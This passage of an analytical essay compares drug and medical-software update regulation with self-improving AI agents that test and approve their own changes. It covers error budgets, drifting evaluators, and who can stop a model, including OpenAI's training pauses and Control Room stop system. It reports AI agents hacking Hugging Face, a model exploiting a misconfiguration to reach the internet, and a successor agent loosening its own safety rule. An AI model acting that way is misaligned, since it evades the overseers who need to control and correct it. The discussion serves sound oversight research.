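| Compare with latest version | 9.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Compare with original version | 2.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 2.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 |

Comparing only with the latest version lowered sensitivity by 0.073, so the software missed 73 more of every thousand patients with the disease. The policy in the last row also used a stricter test, which could explain some of its advantage. But the choice of comparator probably mattered most, since comparing with the original at the ordinary 5% level worked about as well.

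The original was a poor comparator in another simulation, where updates improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved for ten steps at a time. Sensitivity started at 0.697. After 100 steps, comparing updates with the original had led to about 43 approvals and a sensitivity of only 0.749, while comparing them with all approved versions had led to about three approvals and a sensitivity of 0.799. Comparing them with the latest version did slightly better, at 0.801, so that policy doesn't always cause bio-creep. It is most likely to do so when small losses follow one another and each comes with a gain that makes the update look worthwhile.

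Stricter policies also delay good updates. When each proposal was 0.04 better than the current version on both measures, all the policies reached a sensitivity of about 0.80 within 20 steps. But average sensitivity over those steps was 0.753 with the policy that limited bad approvals, 0.771 when only the latest version was the comparator, and 0.790 when every update went through. Waiting does less harm to an agent that already reasons well. When the software started out poor and improved as data accumulated, the gap was wider, with an average sensitivity of 0.825 under the policy that limited bad approvals and 0.922 with no testing.

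The budgeted policies failed when conditions changed. Feng and colleagues made the software's performance rise and fall in cycles. Each update was worse than the current version on average, but better at certain times. The policy that limited bad approvals accepted updates that happened to look good when tested, and ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating. These final figures exaggerate the damage because the two versions being compared were at different points in their cycles. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 0.687 under the policy and 0.712 without updates.

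Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to solve this with a method that learns from experience how readily to approve updates. It can also withhold a prediction for a fixed penalty, perhaps leaving the case to a doctor. In simulations, it learned to withhold predictions more often when performance frequently dropped. If conditions change only gradually, its average loss never exceeds that penalty by more than a chosen margin. The method still needs a correct diagnosis for every patient it learns from.

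### Outcomes the agent did not write

The error guarantees for medical software depend on outcomes that come from outside the software. Feng and colleagues tested each update only on patient data that arrived after the manufacturer proposed the update, so the manufacturer could not have fitted it to those patients. Their tests also needed diagnoses that didn't come from the software.

An error budget limits how often luck makes a bad change look good. It does not protect against a kind of mistake that the tester never notices, no matter how small a share of the budget the agent gives the test.

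Independent outcomes can be hard to get. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer, which is checked against whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. If the test is positive, the doctor may look harder for cancer, so the test influences the outcome used to check it. An agent can do the same by acting on its conclusions. If it abandons a plan that it wrongly judged unsafe, it will never see the plan succeed.

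### Error budgets for self-improving agents

*PACE* (2026) points out that earlier self-modifying systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, chose changes by their scores without treating acceptance as a statistical decision. Several groups have since added the kind of error control Feng and colleagues used.

An agent that keeps reusing one set of test cases learns something about those cases from each result, so its later changes can become fitted to them even if it is trying to improve honestly. Sun, Zeng and colleagues limit this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) by telling the agent only which candidate passed, if any, and never its score. They then divide the error budget among all possible sequences of decisions. If an agent tests one change per round and has accepted three in 19 rounds, there are 969 possible sequences. By their formula, a change in round 200,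 after ten acceptances, must be about 3.3 times as large as one in round 1 for the same test set to detect it reliably.

Sun and colleagues tried this with a language model that proposed up to eight changes per round to a program for classifying forest cover. With 2,000 test cases, choosing the highest scorer led to 75 false improvements over 30 runs, about 19% of all accepted changes. The new method accepted no false improvements, but final performance was almost the same, with gains of 7.02 percentage points for the new method and 7.04 for the simple one. False improvements did little lasting harm here, partly because the program wasn't judging its own successors. Dividing the budget equally among all possible tests also prevented false improvements, but the gain was only 2.35 points.

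*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) allows a non-inferiority margin and limits the share of accepted changes that are worse than the margin permits. Across three benchmarks and two language models, 2.78% of accepted changes brought no improvement, compared with 45.59% when the agent accepted any change that scored higher. The average final gain was also slightly larger, at 24.8 points compared with 23.6.

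However, their method compares candidates only with the current version. Its theoretical limit on the final loss includes the loss tolerated with each accepted change. With the margin of 0.10 used in the experiments, ten accepted changes could in theory lower an agent's score from perfect to zero. Nothing like that happened, but the guarantee doesn't rule out bio-creep.

Stricter methods in the same experiments hardly changed the agent. One accepted no changes in any run, and another accepted three in total. *SGM* (2025) notes that a test can avoid false acceptances by rejecting every proposal, so its error rate means little unless we also know how often it accepts good changes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) acknowledges that its method favours safety over progress and might never accept another change.

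### Do frozen copies restore the baseline?

An agent that has stored all its earlier versions can use any of them as a comparator. Medicine can sometimes do something similar. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* tests several lengths of treatment to find how short a course can be. Testing them all in one trial avoids the bio-creep that could result from testing successively shorter courses in separate trials. An agent could likewise give the candidate and every frozen copy the same arguments, making it practical to compare the candidate with all approved versions.

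An agent could also compare itself with the same earlier version for a limited period. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes how China's medical device regulator does this for software updates that come from new training data. If performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version, the manufacturer has to submit the update for review. The comparison therefore covers all the small changes made since the last registration, although a small test could still miss their combined effect.

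The test cases also need protection. *BRIDGE* (2026) scores each accepted update to a clinical model on a locked set of data put aside at the start. Pu and colleagues recommend using separate evidence to develop a change, to decide whether to accept it, and to report on it later. They recommend that the later reports cover frozen copies of each version.

A frozen copy of the original agent provides a fixed comparator, but the comparison can't stay informative as the agent changes. Suppose the original scores 90% on a locked test and the tenth version scores 99.9%. Later versions may all score 99.9% even if some are much worse at the harder arguments the agent now meets. If the agent adds harder arguments to the test, the original may get only 3% of them right. If the margin allows a candidate to score up to two percentage points below the original, a candidate that scored 1% would pass, so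 the comparison would give almost no protection against bad modifications.

The agent's work can also change while the copy stays the same. Some old antibiotics now work less well because bacteria have become resistant, though the drugs themselves haven't changed. A frozen copy may likewise do badly today because it relies on software that has since changed, so beating it would not show that the candidate was better than its immediate predecessor. The agent's own changes can also alter its work. After it adopts the quicker check, it may take on more of the kinds of arguments it previously had no time for.

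A fixed standard of performance avoids some of these difficulties, because it doesn't depend on how well an old version does. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an agent that analyses whether two drug products deliver the same amount of medicine to the body. Before using each new version of the agent, the system checked that the version rarely declared different products equivalent. In the conditions used for these checks, no version in 20 runs had an estimated error rate above 4.5%. On two datasets that the checks didn't cover, where patients' responses affected whether they dropped out, the rate sometimes slightly exceeded the limit, reaching 5.8%.

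Whichever comparator the agent chooses, it still needs a way to score the answers. A frozen copy of the agent can also judge each argument, but when the two versions disagree, the agent needs some other way to tell which is right.

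## Can the tester be upgraded safely?

A tester that never changes applies the same standard to every version of an agent, but it can fall behind as the agent improves. In an experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a program that writes scientific papers developed under an AI reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so its verdicts could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

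The agent could instead update the tester to keep up. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system that revises its scoring criteria every round to target weaknesses in the agent's latest behaviour. But a higher score from a new tester may mean only that the standard has changed.

### Changing the tester only at set times

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is designed to let the tester change without mixing scores from the old and new testers. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of programs built around a fixed language model. Each program contains a worker, such as a coder or a paper writer, a tester that judges the work, and an editor that can rewrite all of this code, including its own.

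1. It divides the search into *epochs*. During an epoch, one frozen tester judges every worker.
2. Meanwhile, the editor writes new testers. The system scores these challengers on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with answers that neither the agent nor its tester produced. For paper reviewers, the anchor is 100 papers by people, with known decisions to accept or reject them.
3. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the current tester with the challengers. It replaces the tester only if a challenger scores higher on the anchor.
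4. If the tester changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, including scores on cases that the old tester helped to select. It keeps scores that didn't, such as whether a program passed its tests. It also keeps the papers and programs themselves.
5. In the next epoch, the new tester scores stored work again whenever the search returns to it.

A challenger might judge five cases correctly by luck, so the system uses a cautious estimate of its success rate, which the true rate should exceed with 95% probability. A challenger that judged all five of its cases correctly gets 0.61, while one that judged 80 out of 100 correctly gets 0.73.

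When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores instead of deleting them, the ranking of programs barely changed after a new tester arrived. The outdated scores piled up, the system stopped replacing its tester, and the search kept returning to the same programs. To limit rescoring, the system doubles the number of evaluations before each next possible replacement. Rescoring everything at each of these points would then take at most twice as many evaluations as the search itself.

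The editor can't change the anchor or the program that runs the search and records the scores, and it never sees results on the cases that decide which tester wins. An agent that followed this method would have to test its quicker check on arguments whose flaws someone else had established. If the quicker check won, the agent would stop using the old check's verdicts to rank its versions.

### How much accuracy can an upgrade lose?

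Let *Q* be a tester's accuracy on the whole anchor. The system may try a tester on only some of the cases, so it has an estimate of *Q*, which we can suppose is wrong by at most *η*. A new tester wins if its estimate is higher than the old one's. The estimate could be too high by *η* for the new tester and too low by *η* for the old one, so

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2*η*.

With *η* = 0.01, a tester whose accuracy is 0.80 might get an estimate of 0.79. A challenger whose accuracy is just above 0.78 could then get a slightly higher estimate and replace the tester.

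If the agent estimates the current tester's accuracy afresh before each replacement, it can lose 0.02 in accuracy each time, or 0.20 over ten replacements. Accuracy could fall from 0.80 to 0.60 even though each challenger appeared more accurate than the tester it replaced. This resembles bio-creep, except that the losses come from measurement error rather than a chosen margin.

If the agent keeps its original estimate of each tester's accuracy, every replacement has a higher estimate than the tester it replaced, so the tenth replacement has a higher estimate than the original tester. As long as every estimate is accurate to within 0.01, the tenth replacement's true accuracy can be at most 0.02 lower than the original tester's, and the same limit holds for any number of replacements.

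That condition gets harder to meet as the number of challengers grows, because each new estimate is another chance for a large error. An error budget could limit this risk across the whole series of upgrades. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses one in much the same way for an agent's other updates.

The agent could also run every tester on the full anchor, which makes *η* zero. Each replacement must then judge at least one more case correctly than its predecessor. Iacob and colleagues point out that an anchor of *N* equally weighted cases therefore allows at most *N* replacements. A tester that judged all 100 cases correctly could never be replaced, even by one that was far better at everything else.

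A tester's exact score on the anchor is still only an estimate of its accuracy on other work. The anchors used to choose testers in these experiments had between 100 and 114 cases. With 100 cases, chance typically moves the score of a tester that is right 80% of the time by about four percentage points. Estimating its accuracy to within one point with 95% confidence would take about 6,100 cases.

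An anchor, like any set of test cases, also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Sun and colleagues measure how much this overstates improvement as an optimism gap, which is the improvement on the reused cases minus the improvement on cases not used in the search. Iacob and colleagues likewise set aside a third group of cases and used it only after the search had ended.

### Did better testers produce better agents?

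The main coding experiment used DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks. Both the Red Queen system and a baseline scored coders with the benchmark's own tests, but the Red Queen system also had an AI code reviewer, which it could replace. There were only 28 held-out tasks. The Red Queen system's best coder passed 23 of them (82.1%), and the baseline's best coder passed 21 (75.0%). On 166 Polyglot tasks, the same comparison gave 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks.

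Even if the difference is real, the reviewer's verdicts may not have caused it. The system replaced its DeepSWE reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it produced the winning coder. The reviewer's anchor score rose each time, yet every reviewer before the last one accepted at least 82% of the failing programs it saw. Iacob and colleagues conclude that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Work on the reviewer could instead have improved the coder directly, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the two shared or changed both of them.

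Choosing reviewers by their anchor scores did eventually produce a better judge of new work. On 337 programs that an earlier reviewer had also judged, the last reviewer accepted 19% of the failing programs, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47% of the passing programs, compared with 89%. Averaging its accuracy on passing and failing programs gives 64%, compared with 52% for its predecessors and 50% for guessing.

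Its design also differed from the original's. The first reviewer read the task and the proposed change in one step. A later one wrote a checklist from the task description before looking at the change, then inspected the existing code. The last one applied the change to a spare copy of the software before deciding. A fixed anchor had let the system discover a better testing method that nobody had specified in advance.

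### When the anchor misses what matters

The most accurate reviewer in the paper experiments came from the baseline. It agreed with 88% of the known decisions on 100 held-out papers, all written by humans, and accepted 45% of them. When Iacob and colleagues gave it papers from three AI writers, it accepted between 64% and 86%, or 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human papers. Its anchor contained no AI-written papers, so a high score there could not rule out a bias towards them.

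The Red Queen system corrected for it after replacing a reviewer by collecting the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a new reviewer's score came from accepting good human papers, a quarter from rejecting bad human papers, and a quarter from rejecting those AI-written papers.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers. It accepted 29% and 31% of the papers from the two Red Queen writers, but only 10% of those from the baseline's writer. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewers the system favoured before the correction.

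| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | Human papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | 45% |
| Red Queen, before correction | 84% | 42% |
| Red Queen, after correction | 80% | 32% |

Half of the 100 human papers had been accepted in the original decisions. The figures in the table therefore imply that the reviewer accepted 38 of the 50 good papers and four of the 50 bad ones before correction, and 31 good papers and one bad one after it. Much of the correction came from being stricter in general, which meant accepting seven fewer good papers.

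It is also unclear how much of the original gap was bias, because no human expert judged the AI-written papers and some may have deserved acceptance. The correction rewarded reviewers for rejecting every paper in the extra set, whatever its quality. The set also changed with each replacement, which weakens the earlier bound. The possible loss becomes 2*η* plus the most the new set could change any reviewer's score.

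The agent's quicker check could benefit from a similar gap. Suppose an anchor contains 1,000 arguments, of which only 20 are unsound arguments for plausible conclusions. The old check catches all 20, while the quicker one catches ten, which lowers its accuracy by 0.01. But the quicker check searches longer when a conclusion looks doubtful, so it might judge 15 more of the other arguments correctly. Its total accuracy would then be 0.005 higher than the old check's, and it would replace the old check despite missing half of the most dangerous cases. Exact scoring wouldn't prevent this. The agent would have to score those 20 arguments separately and refuse any check that did worse on them, but 20 would be too few to measure small losses.

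### Why some workers can be ranked only within an epoch

The system can compare coders from any two epochs by running their programs against the same tests. It can compare reviewers using the known decisions in the anchor. A newly written paper has no known decision, so the writer's score depends entirely on the current reviewer. If one writer gets 60% of its papers accepted in the third epoch and another gets 45% accepted in the fourth, the second may still be better. The same is true of programs that write mathematical proofs.

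Iacob and colleagues therefore chose the best writer in each epoch and compared these writers afterwards using a fixed panel of four AI reviewers. On average, the panel accepted 21.8% of the baseline writer's papers and 38.8% of those by a Red Queen writer found with about the same amount of computation. Using the same panel makes the writers' acceptance rates comparable, but the rates still measure the panel's opinion.

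The proof experiment shows why it matters who is on the grading panel. Three AI graders marked proofs of 20 Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, and a prover designed by people averaged 4.07. But one of the graders had developed alongside the Red Queen prover. It gave full marks to 60% of that prover's proofs, while the other two did so for 40% and 45%. Without that grader, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed prover 4.08.

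An agent is in the same position when it judges changes that have no answer key. It might have an anchor for finding flaws in arguments but none for deciding whether a five-year plan is wise. It could then upgrade the part of its tester that checks arguments and measure the effect, but its planning scores would start over with each new tester.

### Has the agent changed, or the standard?

Having the old and new testers score the same stored versions of an agent can reveal tester drift and show how much of a rise in scores came from the agent itself. Gong and colleagues recommend this comparison, and Pu and colleagues recommend a similar one whenever a tester changes. Suppose the old version of an agent scored 70% with the old tester, and the new version scored 80% with the new tester. The agent then runs the other two combinations and gets these results.

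| | Old tester | New tester |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 79% |
| New version | 71% | 80% |

Both testers rate the new version one percentage point higher than the old version. Replacing the tester raises either version's score by nine points. So nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the change of tester.

The two testers could also disagree about which version is better, and then no single number would describe how much the agent had improved. To tell which tester is right, the agent still needs cases with known answers.

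A tester can also change without anyone intending it. Many AI testers send their questions to a language model that another company runs, and that company may update the model without notice. Freezing the tester's own code wouldn't prevent this. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests regularly mixing cases with fixed human scores into the tester's ordinary work. Because the cases and their human scores stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between the tester's scores and the human ones must come from the tester. Without such cases, a monitoring system could report that an agent had got worse when the tester had only become stricter.

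### Can a tester improve without an answer key?

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improved its tester without labelled cases. The system makes several attempts at one task, and the tester gathers evidence about each. For a budget spreadsheet, the original tester looked only at labels and headings, while an updated one read the cells needed to check the totals. When the system proposes a new tester, it and the old one report on the same attempts. A fixed reviewer then compares the two reports twice, swapping their order, and the new tester takes over only if it wins both times.

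The full system completed 37.0% of 600 office tasks, compared with 35.4% when the tester's procedures stayed fixed. That difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs, though the full system also did better on two other sets of tasks. Clearer evidence comes from a separate test, in which Lin and colleagues gave the original and improved testers the same six attempts at each task and had each tester help choose the best one. The improved tester raised the pass rate by 4.6 percentage points, and since the attempts were identical, the gain came entirely from better selection.

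Much of this system still stayed fixed, including the task requirements, the reviewer, the rules for accepting changes and the language model's weights. The testers could also inspect real files and records, which sometimes contradicted the worker's reports. Outside answers would still have helped. A system that used the benchmark's own scores during its search completed 42.6% of the tasks, compared with 33.7% for a version of the Red Queen system without its labelled anchor.

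The experiment ran for only three rounds on each task before the system reset its procedures, so it can't show whether the tester would drift over hundreds of upgrades. The reviewer and both testers could also misread evidence in the same way. In one task, the system mistook the date on a file for a business date and chose a failing attempt.

*VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews several other systems with changing evaluators and finds that each still checks an improved evaluator against something external, such as a benchmark or human judgement. One of these systems lets AI agents change their own benchmark but keeps Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, fixed. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid however capable the agents become, but it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

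On this evidence, an agent can improve its tester, but it needs a fixed outside reference that covers the mistakes that matter. The reference will need new cases as the agent takes on new work. Gong and colleagues warn that a fixed reference can miss new kinds of failure, and recommend adding to the old reference rather than replacing it, so that some comparisons with earlier versions remain possible. The agent can help find new cases by searching for arguments on which its old and new testers disagree. But if it also supplies the answers, any blind spot the testers share will carry over into the reference.

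## Who outside the agent can refuse a change?

Someone outside the agent could supply the answers for a fixed reference, but the agent could still adopt a change that did badly on it. A drug regulator, by contrast, can stop a drug. It also has several other functions, which are easy to overlook because in medicine the same agency performs them all.

### What a regulator contributes

A regulator with powers like the FDA's could refuse the new planning method after the agent had finished its trial and concluded that the method was safe. The refusal would hold even if the agent remained convinced, which it probably would if it had become careless in its checking.

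A regulator would also see every result, including the failed trials an agent discarded. An honest agent might throw out a failed trial because the test cases seemed badly chosen, and then run another. If it allows itself up to three attempts, the chance that a barely unacceptable change passes rises from the usual 5% to about 14%.

The regulator would gain nothing by approving the change. An honest agent won't falsify results, but it may have a lot of work waiting for the faster planning, and other people may bear much of the harm if its plans fail. The regulator would also apply a standard that the agent can't edit. An agent on its own sets a protocol before each trial, but it also writes the next protocol, and by then its idea of a serious error may have changed.

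If the planning method did harm after the agent adopted it, a regulator could withdraw permission to use it. Without a regulator, the successor would have to order its own rollback.

When one agent is sponsor, investigator, subject and regulator, it also loses the benefit of having several people examine the same evidence. In a drug trial, the outcome assessors, monitoring committee and regulator share some training and assumptions, but one may still notice a harm the others overlook. An agent that uses the same faculty in all three roles will tend to overlook the same harm each time, as will versions of an agent that share a blind spot.

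The agent also has no patient who can object to a change. Patients sometimes report a symptom nobody had thought to measure, and they can leave a trial if they feel worse. A candidate version of the agent with a careless check doesn't feel worse, and it has no separate point of view from which to complain.

### Rules that a successor can rewrite

An agent without a regulator could give itself a rule, such as "never adopt a candidate that misses more than 2% of the flaws in the stored test". Suppose a later version mistakenly decides that the stored test is out of date and the limit is too strict. It raises the limit to 4% and adopts a candidate that misses 3%. The agent has obeyed its current rule at every step, but it has adopted a candidate that the original rule prohibited.

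A second rule that forbids changes to the first doesn't help if the successor can delete both. A waiting period before any rule change would give the agent time to reconsider, but with the same faulty judgement.

An agent's rule needs someone or something outside the agent to enforce it, such as a person who holds the only password to the test's settings. Ulysses made a similar arrangement before his ship reached the sirens. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. The sailors had wax in their ears, so the song that affected Ulysses didn't affect them.

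AI companies also write rules for themselves, and they can rewrite those rules while deciding whether a model is too risky. A drug company can't rewrite the FDA's standards while the agency is reviewing its drug. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it did pause some of its work. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework. The new version may be stricter, and there were good reasons to update a document that mostly dated from 2023.

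### How the FDA handles software that keeps changing

A rule that nobody can change may turn out to be wrong. The FDA has had to find a compromise for medical software that learns from data. Before 2019, it had typically approved only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input and don't change with use. A significant change generally required a new review, which would be slow for software that might improve every month.

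The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, suggested reviewing a plan for future changes along with the original product. One part of the plan describes what the manufacturer expects the software to become, such as a more sensitive detector of breast lesions. The paper calls this a "region of potential changes" around the original. The other part describes how the manufacturer will make and test those changes, including what data it will use.

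The table shows what would happen to different changes under the proposal. The last column covers the hypothetical case in which an outside authority has approved a similar plan for the agent's quicker check.

| Change | What the manufacturer does | Equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Falls within the approved plan | Tests it as the plan requires, records it and releases it without a new review | Shortens the search within an approved range |
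| Keeps the same use but needs a different plan | Asks the FDA for a "focused review" of the plan | Wants to search for less time than the range allows |
| Goes beyond the approved use | Applies for a new review | Wants to use the check to approve its own modifications |

In the paper's example of an excessive change, software that monitors healing scars from photographs of skin would start diagnosing melanoma. A plan for improving the software would not allow this, because a mistake about melanoma could be far more serious. The manufacturer would also report periodically to the FDA on its updates and on the software's performance in use.

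The 2019 paper was only a proposal, and said that the FDA might need new legal powers to carry it out fully. The agency has since adopted the main idea. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that final guidance in December 2024 let manufacturers get permission for future modifications in their first application. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact.

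The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make each change in it without another application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. So the FDA no longer has the chance to refuse each listed update, but it can still refuse the plan and decide how far it extends.

An agent could use this arrangement for many small changes, but it would face a difficulty that a manufacturer doesn't. A medical device has a stated use, which helps show when a change goes too far, while an agent that plans, writes software and negotiates contracts has no comparable boundary. So the authority would have to list particular parts of the agent and say how far each may change.

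The other difficulty arises if an agent carries out its own plan. When a manufacturer updates its lesion detector, the update doesn't affect the staff who test the next one. But an agent's twentieth version would have to follow methods that the authority approved for the first, and it may interpret an instruction to use "a representative set of arguments" differently, even if the wording hasn't changed. The plan would therefore have to send any change that affects the tester back for review, which might include most changes to general reasoning. It would also have to set its limits against earlier versions as well as the latest, since the update policies that Feng and colleagues simulated could otherwise allow small losses to add up.

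### Who could stop a model in late 2026?

Nobody can refuse the changes an agent makes to itself on an unsupervised machine. At the largest AI companies in late 2026, however, people started and stopped the training runs, and both companies and governments had delayed models.

OpenAI paused training twice within three months. In July, its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller tests. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The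 Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

Under the rules described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration.

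OpenAI can also stop a running model through a system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works.

1. A researcher starts a job, such as an experiment or a test, and the job gets an identification number from Control Room. A job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
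3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated and denies its later requests. No more output appears after 35 seconds at most.

OpenAI put this stop in the software that runs the models because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to hold it reliably. An agent that altered its own job's code would therefore not remove the stop. The same separation would protect the tester in the running example.

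Control Room also denies every request if it breaks down. OpenAI similarly expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. These defaults matter because a person with weak or no evidence doesn't have to prove that something is wrong before the model stops. Drug regulation has the same default, since a company can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it. An agent working alone could adopt this default too, but a later version of the agent could reverse it.

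The people who make these decisions are outside the model but inside the company. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In a drug trial, both bodies would be part of the sponsor, which has a stake in the product even if their members are scrupulous.

The US government has also intervened. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release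 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The government therefore has some power to refuse and to withdraw, but its standards are hard to examine. The Information reported in early November that officials would not disclose details of the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Because the standard is secret, a company can't edit it, but outsiders also can't tell whether the government applies it consistently.

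Congress was considering more formal powers, but none of the three main proposals was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

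The FDA can stop a drug trial before anyone takes the drug. For AI models, a check at release comes too late for some problems, because a model can help build its successor without being released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use only where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. Evaluators inside the companies could examine a model earlier, while it is writing code for the next one.

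### How independent are the outsiders?

Some outside evaluators already have access of this kind, but they can't refuse anything. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risks of automating AI research. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

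METR reviewed the next report in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic didn't need METR's approval to continue.

Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and to disclose how far they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing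 but can't judge it for themselves, which is a real loss because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR has less of a stake in approval than a company does. Its *Featured Research* page says that it accepts no payment for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. Even an unpaid evaluator may find it harder to be blunt if it needs a company's permission to work than if it has a legal right to enter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

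Evaluators can also be independent of the company but still rely on its models. If a model wrote the tests, ran them and summarised the results, a person who approves the change after reading the summary is relying on that model's judgement.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is the level just below full autonomy, where the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured. The figure is a share of work, so it doesn't mean that Claude made 26% of the decisions about its successor.

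Comparable figures for the rest of the industry are scarce. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on how far companies had automated AI research, or how far improvements in models came from ideas produced by AI. It also found that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors, though this offers no reassurance about undisclosed systems.

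Anthropic has described several ways in which Claude helps test Claude. *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen an unhelpful next step. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better suggestion. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

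Anthropic warns that this comparison between people and models was uneven, because the company deliberately picked moments when the person had room to improve. The judge may also have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. The increase might still reflect better research judgement, but the test would be more convincing if people had judged some of the same pairs.

Another of Anthropic's tests doesn't have this problem. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The score is based on measured running time, so it doesn't depend on Claude's assessment of Claude, but it also doesn't show whether a model has chosen the right experiment.

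OpenAI's tests of its containment fall somewhere between these. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape other restrictions. Engineers can confirm a successful escape without trusting the model, but if every attempt fails, the result depends on how hard and how cleverly the models tried.

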